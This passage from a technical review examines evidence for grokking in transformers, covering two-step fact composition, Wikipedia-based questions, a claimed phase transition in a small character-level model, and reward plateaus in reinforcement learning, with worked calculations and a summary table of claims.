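The clearest cases come from small transformers that learn facts from scratch. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. (They are a different group from Wang, Yang and colleagues, who studied token learning.) The training set contained all the single facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of the two-step facts that follow from them, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested the network on two-step facts it had not seen.

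Training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000, but test accuracy had not yet exceeded 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. This is grokking by any of the usual definitions, because the training set was fixed, the network had fitted it, and the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in training. The run above used a ratio of 7.2. At a ratio of 18, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training set, so there was no delay. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio at 9 left roughly the same number of passes through the data between the training and test curves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its size, is the critical factor in grokking, and present this as a correction to the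 idea of a critical data size.

The two ideas may be closer than they suggest. In this world, the ratio can't exceed about 19, so ratios of 7.2, 9 and 18 correspond to roughly 38%, 47% and 95% of the possible two-step facts. The ratio therefore measures the fraction of the table used for training, which Bi and colleagues varied for modular addition. Adding entities enlarges the whole table, whereas Varma and colleagues, who proposed the critical size, kept the table the same and changed how much of it the network was trained on.

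Wang and colleagues explain this using Varma and colleagues' idea of efficient circuits. At a ratio of 7.2 inferred facts to each single fact, a network that memorises everything has to store 8.2 facts per single fact. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, one for each step of the reasoning. The combining network's advantage grows with the ratio but doesn't depend on the number of entities. As the theory predicts, stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

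To find those steps inside the network, they replaced internal signals with signals from other inputs and checked whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers found the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. The intermediate entity was already visible before grokking, but its effect on the answer was small and grew during the delay. Wang and colleagues infer that the network had first memorised most two-step answers directly.

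*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a different account of a transformer that shares weights between layers. It reports that the network follows the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking, and that grokking integrates memorised facts into that path. The architectures differ, so both accounts could be right. The paper also questions how well a grokked network can apply its circuit to new facts.

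Wang and colleagues had already found one limit. They left 5% of the single facts out of every two-step training example. The network learned these facts individually but never learned to combine them, even after 2 million training steps. The second step needs a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and training had not put one there. Sharing weights between layers improved the results.

The network did better when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It again generalised late, but it could also use facts that had appeared only on their own in training. It looked up both facts in the same lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy. A network that groks one kind of reasoning therefore can't necessarily apply it to every fact it has learned.

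### From invented facts to Wikipedia

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce the same effect with questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only about 0.5 combined facts for each single fact. They cite a minimum of about 3.6 for slow generalisation, so they used a language model to generate more facts of both kinds.

| Task | Single facts, before and after | Combined facts, before and after | New ratio | Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations |
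|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 → 1,000 | 60 → 8,000 | 8 | 96% |
| Composition | 200 → 800 | 100 → 5,000 | 6.25 | 7% |

A small transformer trained on the original comparison data reached 100% training accuracy but scored 59% on unfamiliar combinations, with no late improvement. With the extra data, it improved late. On composition, accuracy reached 93% on familiar kinds but did not jump late on unfamiliar combinations. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between comparison and composition. When full paragraphs replaced short statements of fact, the network learned more slowly and gained less.

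Abramov and colleagues describe the result as grokking on real-world data, but more than 99% of the combined comparison facts could be new material, and some of the generated facts were false. The experiment is better evidence that a suitable data ratio can produce grokking than that natural text has such a ratio. They also show that natural text often lacks one, because the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in a large random network of facts can't exceed the average number of facts per entity, and real collections of facts are usually sparse.

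### A phase transition in generated words?

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, instead claim to find a phase transition. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around steps 230–250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked. The loss curves showed no comparable break.

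Their main measure divides the generated text into windows of 21 words and counts the correct words in each. The index of dispersion is

D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

D equals 1 for random, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. During training, D for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while D for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as a change from scattered successes to regular word use.

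A gradual rise in accuracy could produce the same exchange. If each word is correct independently with probability q, the number of correct words in a window follows a binomial distribution with mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so D is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, D falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect words, although the words never become more regularly spaced.

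Hong and Hong also report brief reversals in D and in a second measure of distance from a Poisson distribution. A steady rise in q can't explain these reversals, but a temporary fall in q would affect both measures at once, so the two measures are weaker as independent evidence than they appear. Comparing the counts with a binomial distribution would be a better test.

Even a real break would not establish a strict phase transition, because Hong and Hong use training time as the control parameter, test only one model size, and leave finite-size scaling to future work. The change isn't grokking either, because it happens well before the loss settles and the test for a correct word uses the training vocabulary.

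### Long stretches without reward

Some researchers also use "grokking" for reinforcement learning runs in which the reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from the training problems, this is closer to abrupt learning, because the model hasn't learned to solve those problems before the reward rises.

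A simple calculation shows how the plateau can arise. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and suppose that one adjustable score θ determines it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Gradient ascent on the average reward changes θ at the rate p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is tiny, it changes very slowly. It takes about 905 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 95 to rise from 1% to 10%, and only 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. A model that starts at 1% instead of 0.1% therefore reaches 90% more than eight times sooner.

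Real training uses sampled answers, which can lengthen the delay. If the success probability p is 0.1% and the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, it has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success, so a method that learns by comparing those attempts usually has nothing to learn from. Easier problems or partial credit could help. Stronger weight decay, a common remedy for a grokking delay, doesn't address the missing reward.

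Grokking is still possible in reinforcement learning, but showing it would take separate reward curves for a fixed set of training problems and for held-out problems.

### Does grokking matter in realistic training?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* calls grokking an edge case, meaning a phenomenon that challenges intuition but isn't prominent in practice. It says grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models, where test curves typically follow training curves closely. It also notes that researchers have no strict definition of grokking, but tend to consider a run more "grokking-like" if the gap between training and test improvement is longer, the training fit is closer to perfect, and the late jump in test performance is sharper.

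The experiments on combining facts weaken the view that grokking is limited to arithmetic, but they do little to answer this objection, because their networks trained on small, fixed collections of facts, with ratios the researchers chose. Li and colleagues studied a realistic training run, but their definition of memorisation is too loose to identify grokking. The sceptical view is therefore better supported for ordinary pre-training, although few studies have looked for repeated, closely fitted examples within it.

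The same sceptical paper argues that grokking is still worth studying as a model of hidden progress, because studying it leads researchers to develop better progress measures. The paper also cites work in which models kept improving at resisting adversarial inputs (inputs designed to cause mistakes) and handling unfamiliar kinds of data after ordinary validation performance had levelled off. A developer who watches only validation performance could miss such gains, whether or not the model is grokking.

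| Claim | Main evidence | Best-supported label |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE groks locally during pre-training (Li and colleagues) | Benchmark answers improve after the loss on similar text settles, but that text need not have been memorised | Uneven learning |
| Transformers grok two-step facts (Wang and colleagues) | Near-perfect test accuracy after about 50 times the steps needed to fit a fixed training set | Grokking |
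| Transformers grok Wikipedia questions (Abramov and colleagues) | A late rise on comparison with mostly generated data, and none on unfamiliar compositions | Grokking on comparison only |
| A small language model has a phase transition (Hong and Hong) | Word statistics change early in training, at one model size | Change during ordinary learning; strict transition untested |
| Reinforcement learning produces grokking | Reward on training problems stays near zero, then rises | Abrupt learning |
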